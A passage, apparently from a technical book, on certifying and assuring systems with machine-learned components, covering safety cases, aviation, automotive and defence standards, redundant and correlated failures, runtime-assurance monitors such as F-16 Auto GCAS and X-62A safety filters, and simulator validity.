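People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, probably because leaked fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years earlier.

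Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

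Nancy Leveson, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with John Thomas, turned this into a general objection in 2011. She argued that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will find supporting evidence, give it too much weight and explain away any evidence against it. She thinks they should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysts do. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

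Supporters answer that a case can include the search for its own weaknesses. They call a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim a defeater. The objection about 50 stones in a row is a defeater for the operator sub-claim. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list as many defeaters as they can and become more confident as they eliminate them. This is close to what Leveson wants, but the method works only if someone thinks of the right defeaters, and a team that believes its system is safe may list only those it can easily answer.

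Outside reviewers can help because they didn't build the system and lose nothing by finding a fault. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not done its job properly. Reviewers need enough time, access to the evidence and the power to withhold approval.

Engineers could measure how well reviewers find flaws in an assurance case by planting some in a finished one. Suppose they plant 20, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 21 genuine flaws. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the genuine ones, the reviewers catch 70%, so the case probably had about 30 genuine flaws, of which 9 remain. Much of the usual evidence for assurance cases is weaker than this. In a 2017 study for NASA, for example, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill assessed the claimed benefits by reviewing the literature and interviewing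 practitioners, who don't know how many flaws they missed.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and the work of people who know the aircraft. Keeping them seems right, because the people behind the Nimrod's case would probably have treated any other required document the same way. Better tools may add to the temptation to do so. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the finalists in the European aviation regulator's first "AI Olympics" included an AI assistant for engineers who work through certification requirements. Such an assistant could save a lot of time, but if it also makes a convincing case easier to write, reviewers can infer less from a well-written one.

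### Approval by prescribed process

Conventional aircraft software is certified differently, mainly under DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Engineers first classify the possible effects of a software failure, which determines the software's level. The levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D. The objectives include tracing the code to the requirements and, at level A, showing through tests that each condition in a decision can affect its outcome.

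When certification follows a prescriptive standard, developers carry out the activities it lists. They don't have to argue that these activities make the software safe, because the committee that wrote the standard has already decided that they do. All applicants therefore face the same demands, and writing persuasively gains them little. But the committee needed decades of experience with conventional software to make that decision, and nobody has comparable experience with neural networks.

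A prescribed process doesn't remove false assumptions either. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 Max in 2017, but one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if the flight-control software pushed the nose down by mistake.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains where learned components don't fit the existing rules. The rules expect people to design software from requirements, in a form others can read and audit, and to trace the source code back to those requirements. A neural network doesn't fit because its detailed design comes from training.

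### Europe's W-shaped process

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines its approach, learning assurance, as planned, systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the component meets its requirements, that it works on data it has not seen, and that small disturbances don't disrupt it.

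EASA draws the process as a W, which is a V-model with an extra dip in the middle. The developers go down the left side through requirements and data to training, and up again to verify the trained model. They then go down a second time to put the model on the aircraft's computer, and up to verify it there. Pai's camera system, which warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while they taxi, can illustrate the steps:

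1. **Requirements.** The developers write down the permitted error rate and the component's own operating domain, which includes camera properties such as blur from vibration. They also set requirements for the data, such as known origin and correct labels.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean the pictures, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. No picture in the test set may appear in either of the others.
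3. **Training.** Before they begin, they record the type of model, the objective function and the acceptable levels of error and stability.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They test the model on the test set, still on the computers they used to develop it.
5. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which may store each number with fewer digits.
6. **Verification of the converted model.** They use the test set again, because rounding can change an answer that was close to the boundary between "sign" and "no sign". Then they integrate the component and check it against its requirements.

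The rest of the aircraft still follows the normal V-model. Compared with conventional software rules, learning assurance adds detailed requirements for the training data, control of the training process and a second round of verification. EASA also wants the system to record data in service so developers can notice when its performance changes.

Data completeness is one of the hardest things to check. One way is to divide each parameter of the operating domain into ranges and count the pictures in every combination. Four parameters with five ranges each give 625 combinations, which is manageable. Ten parameters give almost 10 million, and most will be empty. MLEAP, a European research project that EASA refers to, found that developers have to assess completeness case by case with several methods, and mostly with a lot of expert judgement. EASA also had the project study generalisation and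 robustness.

Another demand is a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in service. If the developers have n independent test pictures that played no part in training, then with 95% confidence the test error differs from the true error by at most

√(ln 40 / 2n).

For 10,000 pictures this is 1.4 percentage points. Pai set the permitted miss rate at 10% per image, so a network that just met this limit in the test would miss at most 11.4% in service. That is below the roughly 12.4% that the safety assessment could tolerate. But the formula assumes that the test pictures come from the same conditions as those in service, so it cannot show how the network handles a new kind of sign. EASA also mentions bounds based on the model's complexity and training error, but for large networks these often exceed 100%, which makes them useless.

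EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives, so it initially limits what it will accept. A component trained on labelled data may not contain any item at level A or B, and one trained on unlabelled data may contain only level D items. EASA also will not accept a system that keeps learning in service. Designers can sometimes develop a conventional item to a lower level if an independent item backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this for items inside a learned component.

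### Where aviation rules stand in late 2026

The industry standard that would put learning assurance into practice, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the working group's next meeting is set for 7 December. The supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

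The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. On aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, the same limit as in EASA's concept paper. For air traffic systems on the ground, it goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit, so an applicant could follow the standard and still have a component that EASA would not accept. The first edition does not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

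They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That definition may be adequate for the learned component alone, but it would not cover the nose-dip hazard, where the network made no error. They respond that the existing system-level safety processes still apply, and that engineers who use the standard must first complete a functional hazard assessment.

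European rules are moving at about the same speed. EASA (2026) published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA says the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and should maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's website still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them, as Ryan reported. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the planned date.

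EASA distinguishes between AI that assists people (level 1), AI that works with them under their oversight (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). At level 3, a person may supervise from elsewhere or not be present at all. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. The roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and the agency prefers to begin with low-risk uses. Because the roadmap is a plan, applicants can't show compliance with it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify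 AI components with confidence.

In September 2026, EASA told other aviation authorities that people were already "exploring" AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, but it did not name any learned component that it had certified. There may be approvals for minor functions, and an authority can agree special conditions with an applicant before a standard exists. But no learned component could have qualified under EASA's 2024 guidance for a function whose failure might be catastrophic, because the standard was still in draft and levels A and B were excluded.

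### Road vehicles

Cars with learned components have been on the road for years, mainly because approval rules focus on how the vehicle behaves. Under United Nations Regulation 152, testers drive a car towards another car and a pedestrian dummy, and check whether automatic emergency braking slows it enough. Whether the camera uses a neural network does not affect the result. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

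Such tests are good at exposing a brake that doesn't work, but they show little about rare failures. Even 29 successful runs under the same conditions would establish a reliability of only 90%. Two newer documents therefore deal with the engineering behind the vehicle:

- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from December 2024, extends existing car safety standards to AI. These cover both broken parts and functions that work as designed but perform inadequately, such as a camera that misses pedestrians in fog. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI, manage its data, monitor it in service and provide an assurance argument.
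- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, asks for a safety case for a complete automated vehicle. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. Instead it contains long lists of things that developers may have forgotten, and they must address each one or justify leaving it out. Independent assessors check the case.

The lists in UL 4600 are a practical way to counter confirmation bias because they show developers defeaters that other people have identified. The lists can't include hazards that nobody has encountered yet, so UL 4600 also calls for developers to track how the vehicle performs in service and update the safety case.

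### What approval means in defence

A military system may need several approvals, each for a different purpose. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies only to weapons, so the mine detector would not need approval under it. The directive would apply if the Army added a gun that could select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, such a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It must also undergo realistic testing and a legal review. Unless the weapon is exempt, senior officials review it before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one,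 for urgent military need. The directive sets no numerical error rate that a weapon has to meet, so approval means that these officials accept the weapon and the evidence for it.

People also disagree about which weapons the directive covers. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters to engineers because the definition determines whether a programme has to go through the senior reviews.

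The mine detector would come under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual came from the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025. It distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Adjusting the settings that control training | Yes |
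| Test | Measuring the finished model in the same way for developers and testers | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the others. It contains both familiar and new conditions and grows over time. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, although they still learn something from each result. Testers should report results for familiar and new conditions separately, because the overall score depends on the proportion of each.

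The Department of Defense also tells programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The test strategy must include data cards, model cards and a plan to monitor for changes that require more testing. Testers must support monitoring in the field, including ways to restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. They assess whether the complete system is effective and suitable, and the programme's decision-makers use their report. Neither the manual nor the directive sets a general pass mark.

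The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so a programme that wants to field a language model can't rely on its procedures. The programme could still build an assurance case, since Kapusta and colleagues include generative AI in their framework and ask for strategies to limit what it can do.

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in November 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The ministry tells its teams how to apply its ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life, and each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for this. The general British rules for military equipment still apply and require a safety case. A British mine detector would therefore need an argument that its own users and engineers can defend, as Haddon-Cave asked for after the Nimrod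 accident.

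## Architectures that contain an unreliable component

An assurance case for a fallible detector depends on the rest of the system catching enough of the detector's errors. Engineers often say that a trustworthy system can have less trustworthy parts. To build such a system, they can add another component that does the same job, or a simple monitor that overrules the learned component before it causes harm. Either design can fail if the added part makes the same mistakes as the original.

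### A camera and a radar

Suppose the convoy's lead vehicle has a camera that misses 10% of mines and a radar that misses 5%. Neither meets the requirement to find 96%. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss only 0.5% of mines (0.1 × 0.05), so a vehicle that stops when either one gives an alarm would find 99.5%.

But a small mine on stony ground may be hard for both sensors. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between misses, the chance that both miss is

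ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If the radar's and camera's misses have a correlation of 0.3, the share of mines that both miss is 2.5%, five times the share for independent misses. The camera then misses about half of the mines that the radar misses, instead of a tenth.

The pair still finds 97.5% of mines, so it meets the requirement although neither sensor does so alone. It would do so up to a correlation of about 0.53. Testers don't need to know the correlation, because they can test the pair as a single detector with the usual 74 mines. To claim 99.5%, an engineer would need 598 mines without a miss. Multiplying the two miss rates instead would assume that the sensors miss independently, and at very high levels of reliability nobody can run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that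 experiments can't justify the assumption at those levels, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

Stopping when either sensor raises an alarm also combines their false alarms. If each sensor gives one false alarm every 2 km, the vehicle may stop 20 times on a 20 km route, and the commander accepts only ten stops. Requiring both sensors to agree before the vehicle stops would remove most false alarms, but the vehicle would then miss 12.5% of mines, more than with the camera alone. A person can also act as the other detector, but shared errors remain a problem.

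### Programs and models that fail together

Duplicate hardware works well because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, which fails because of design faults. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that they could run several versions of a program and use the majority result.

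Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

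Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a program from the University of California at Irvine failed too.

Some parts of the problem were hard. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

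In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

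Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, though it would have failed less than once on average if failures had been independent. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average, more than a single program, presumably because two of their three programs had the same fault. A buyer who picks three programs therefore has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no failures and a one-third chance of gaining little or nothing.

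These were conventional programs written by AI. Learned models that answer questions directly also tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, in which combining different models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected if their errors were independent. It also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that errors correlate more strongly as models become more capable.

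Buying models from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent, since the companies train on much of the same public data. Engineers have better reason to expect different errors from sensors that use different physics, such as a camera and a radar, but they still have to measure whether the errors differ. They should also look for anything that both channels use. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two paths for checking satellite records. Both imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about a satellite's status code, even when the table was wrong.

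An architecture can also compare two channels without trusting either to decide. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works without determining which program is right, but it requires a safe state and does not catch an error that both programs share.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, verified monitor can take control from a learned component during operation. The monitor only has to detect when the system is about to become unsafe, which is often much easier than performing the learned component's task well.

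Suppose a learned controller drives an uncrewed truck towards a closed gate at 10 metres per second. The brakes take half a second to act and then slow the truck at 3 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor takes the truck's position and speed, and calculates where the truck would stop if it carried out the command until the next check and then braked fully.
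3. If the truck would stop short of the gate with some distance to spare, the switching rule passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the rule hands control to the fallback, which applies the brakes.
5. The fallback keeps control until a release condition holds, for example until the truck has stopped and an operator has looked at the situation.

The recoverable region is the set of all states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. At 10 metres per second, the truck needs 21.7 metres to stop: 5 metres before the brakes act and 16.7 metres while they slow it. If it is 20 metres from an obstacle, a collision is already inevitable. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback earlier, at perhaps 25 metres, to allow for the time until the next check and a small margin. At 5 metres per second, the truck needs only 6.7 metres to stop, so it can get much closer before the monitor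 has to switch.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why this design suits learned components. The safety argument covers the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, and holds whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers can verify these simple parts by testing and formal proof, then retrain the controller without repeating that work. This avoids one of the worst problems with testing learned components, the need for separate trials of each new version.

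However, the argument holds only if the system has a fallback that is safe wherever the monitor may use it. An aircraft can't stop as a truck can, so it may have to circle instead. The engineers' model of the truck must also be accurate enough, since wet ground would lengthen the braking distance. Even a safe system may not be useful if the learned controller is so poor that the fallback takes over every few minutes. The truck may never deliver its supplies, and standing still has its own dangers. Hobbs and colleagues think runtime assurance should supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail.

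The most important condition for the convoy is that the monitor must be able to measure the danger. The truck's monitor has the gate's location, but the convoy relies on the detector to locate the mines, and a monitor that already had their locations would make the detector unnecessary. Runtime assurance can keep the vehicle below 10 km/h or hold the brakes on after an alarm, but it can't raise the alarm when the detector misses a mine.

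The agent that orders spare parts is more like the truck. A short conventional program can hold any order that exceeds the engineers' limits until a person approves it. This check has to happen before the order is sent to the supplier, while it can still be withdrawn. An order for the wrong part at a normal price would still pass the check.

### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

Suppose the truck's distance sensor reads 5 metres too far. Even if the monitor's software has no fault, it switches to the fallback when the sensor shows 25 metres and the gate is only 20 metres away. The fallback brakes as designed, but the truck hits the gate at about 11 km/h.

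If engineers know that the sensor may be wrong by up to 5 metres, they can switch at 30 metres instead. This reduces performance somewhat, since the truck has to brake earlier even when the sensor is right. An error with no known limit is harder to handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that a component is still sending signals and that its readings lie within a reasonable range. These would catch a dead sensor or a distance of minus 40 metres, but not a plausible reading that is 5 metres off. A separate sensor can reveal such an error by giving a different reading, although it may fail in the same dust.

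Giving the monitor the same learned perception as the controller is particularly risky. If the shared network wrongly reports that the gate is open, the controller will accelerate and the monitor will not stop it. Both then make the same mistake, much like the two programs from Virginia and Irvine.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, to monitor a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

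In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

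The designers also considered faulty sensing. If the navigation system reverses up and down, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it depends on and does not act if one of them has failed. This is reasonable with a pilot on board, who can still fly without protection, but an uncrewed aircraft would need another fallback. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it can't avoid an obstacle missing from the database.

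Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers flew it for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's maker from around 2019, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports that 34 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. That is about two and a half crashes a year, and Lockheed Martin's count also comes to about two and a half saves a year. The match is encouraging, but the number of aircraft and their flying hours will have changed. Neither count of saves includes the number of protected aircraft that crashed anyway, so AFRL's claim that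 the system can prevent 98% of such deaths is an estimate of what it can do, not a rate measured in service. The saves are still much stronger evidence than most practices in this field have, because they involved real pilots in real dives.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 for testing experimental flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights with AI agents for DARPA and the Air Force, including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

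Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disengage the AI at any time. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which turn off the experimental software and restore the normal F-16 controls if a flight exceeds set limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) treats these trips as another layer of runtime assurance, behind any monitor in the experiment itself.

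This protection allowed the team to change the software quickly. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in total, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers retrained the agents daily and updated the control laws overnight for the next morning's flight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Under a conventional approval process, each such change could have grounded the aircraft for far longer.

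Kohler reports that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take over flying. Officials would not say how often the AI won. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that the chance of a flight needing no takeover was at least 87%, at 95% confidence. Kohler doesn't say how many automatic trips occurred, so the pilots' record doesn't show how often the agents reached a limit.

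The flights have continued with more demanding tasks. In February 2026, The Aviationist (2026) reported that students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had flown missile-evading agents through more than 100 test points. Engineers corrected the code and had it back in the aircraft within hours. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept another jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Such agents had previously used simulated target data, so these flights exposed the agent to real sensor errors. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel test of rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within its operating limits, but gives no results and doesn't say whether the safety pilots intervened. In July, DARPA (2026) announced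 that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

A flight in which the monitor is never needed is poor evidence that it works. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a September 2024 test of a safety filter on the X-62A, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break through limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a fallback command rather than switching abruptly between them. The fallback is a level turn away from the boundary, and it gets more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit.

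The filter completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft inside its altitude and position limits. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter's model simplifies how the aircraft's controls respond. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. These faults are small, but the overshoot shows that a mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it.

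In separate flight tests, learned controllers have flown without their safety pilots taking over, and a safety filter has withstood a human pilot's deliberate attempts to break its limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines the two by placing a monitor over a neural network that has to avoid another aircraft, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. We would learn more from a flight test in which engineers deliberately install a bad agent than from another series of successful dogfights.

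### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The aircraft monitors work with altitude, speed and position. For a camera, engineers would like a monitor that detects when a picture differs too much from the training data and could then slow the vehicle or call the operator. The simplest version treats a picture as unfamiliar when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Other versions compare the network's internal response to a picture with its responses to the training pictures.

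Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then measure the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also pass. In a 2018 experiment with small photographs, Liang, Li and Srikant reduced it from 34.7% with plain confidence to 4.3% with a method called ODIN, but they had used examples of unfamiliar pictures to choose the method's settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) averaged the miss rate over six collections of unfamiliar pictures and got 51% with plain confidence and 33% with their own method, which uses a score they call energy. The miss rate thus depends heavily on which unfamiliar pictures the researchers choose, and nobody can know in advance which ones a convoy will meet.

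Even an imperfect monitor can be useful. The earlier component fails in 1.1% of cases, mostly because 1% are of a new kind. If a monitor catches two-thirds of the new cases and the operator handles those correctly, the failure rate falls to about 0.4%. But the monitor also rejects 5% of familiar pictures, which at 30 frames a second produces one or two false warnings every second. The team could wait for several warnings in a row before acting, but false warnings, like misses, may come in runs.

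A monitor based on the network's confidence also misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. The Air Force's missile-finding program was highly confident even when it was wrong, so such a monitor would have let most of its mistakes through. Conventional sensors such as a light meter, a dust sensor and a speedometer are a useful addition because they can show, independently of the network, that the convoy has left its operating domain. They will detect nightfall, but not a new type of mine on dry sand at noon.

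## Simulators, test beds and ranges

Testers need a test bed to find out whether a monitor detects nightfall, or how a detector responds to a new type of mine. They must decide how much of the test bed to simulate. Simulated parts cost little to run and harm nobody, but each may differ from the real thing in a way that changes the result.

### From pure simulation to service

In a pure simulation, software replaces the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. The convoy's engineers could run thousands of drives overnight and search for combinations of sun, dust and camera height that make the detector fail. A simulation takes little effort to run but can take a lot of work to build. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes collecting hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans, photographs and position data to make a digital copy of a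 test site in California. Replaying a recorded drive is simpler, but the recording stays the same whatever the software does. If the software brakes, the next picture still comes from a vehicle that kept going.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real part, often the vehicle's own computer, to a simulation of everything else. It can show whether the software runs fast enough on that computer. *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (Saeed, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kong and colleagues in which steering programs ranked differently in simulation and on a tenth-scale racing car. Kong and colleagues attributed the difference to delays in the programs that needed the most calculation. A hardware-in-the-loop rig with the car's computer could have revealed such delays before anyone drove the car. The rig costs money, and because the computer runs at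 its normal speed, an hour of driving takes an hour to test.

Mixed testing puts a real vehicle in a partly simulated world. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle drives across empty ground while its software receives simulated images. In mixed reality, the software receives images from the real camera with virtual objects added. The convoy could then meet a virtual mine on a real track, with real dust and brakes, without putting anyone in danger. But testers need space and must track the vehicle precisely, and Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) warn that highly realistic versions may be quite expensive.

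Armed forces do something similar on a larger scale, called live, virtual and constructive testing. Live participants are real people with real equipment, virtual ones are real people in simulators, and constructive ones are simulated forces. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of testing for autonomous systems.

An instrumented range is real ground with equipment that records where everything is. The convoy's testers could lay inert mines at surveyed positions and see what the complete system does. Ranges also provide measurements for checking simulators, but they take a lot of labour. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half-day for about 25 runs. If the team had to set up again every morning, the 299 failure-free runs that show 99% reliability would take eight people 12 days.

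Only monitoring in service directly measures how often a system fails in actual use. But users experience the failures, and the evidence arrives after the decision to field the system. Developers can reduce the risk by running a new version in the background, where it controls nothing, and comparing its outputs with the current version's. As with a replay, the weakness is that the vehicle never carries out the new version's commands.

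### Validity for a purpose

A simulator is valid for a stated purpose if, in the conditions that matter, its errors are too small to change the decision it is meant to support. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies and distinguish four purposes: finding failures, comparing versions, deciding whether a system passes, and estimating risk in service. An engineer looking for failures can tolerate some false alarms, since a few runs on a track will show which failures are real. For an official deciding whether a system passes, the greater risk is false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality.

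*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles. The engineers interviewed for it thought that a simulator good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its path may be unsuitable for testing what its cameras detect, because shadows, reflections and materials are hard to reproduce.

A simulator can also look realistic and still be invalid, because more realistic scenery does not correct errors in timing. The convoy must issue its stop command while the mine is at least 4.7 metres away. Suppose a simulation omits a tenth of a second of computing delay, and the command comes at 4.8 metres. At 10 km/h the real vehicle travels another 28 centimetres during that delay, so its command comes at about 4.5 metres, which is too late.

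Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the Army has two early designs for the mine detector. Design A looks for round outlines, so stones confuse it. Design B relies on heat, and stones make no difference to it. The simulator's makers have scattered the same moderate number of stones on sand and on gravel, whereas real sand has few and real gravel has many. The shares of mines found are:

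| Design | Sand | Gravel | Half sand, half gravel | One-fifth sand, four-fifths gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in reality | 98% | 86% | 92% | 88.4% |
| A, in simulation | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| B, in both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Engineers who check the simulator on a test track with equal amounts of sand and gravel will find that its results match the track's exactly for both designs. They then simulate the convoy's actual route, which is four-fifths gravel. In the simulation, design A finds 92% of mines and design B finds 90%, so they choose A. On the real route A finds only 88.4%, which makes it the worse design. Running the simulation a million times would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. They would have discovered the error by comparing the results for sand and gravel separately.

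Two errors in a simulator's output can together reveal a fault. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car with a real one under matched conditions. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because a real car rolls more when it accelerates harder to the side. Neither the simulated data nor the real data showed the defect on its own.

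### The same scenarios in simulation and on the track

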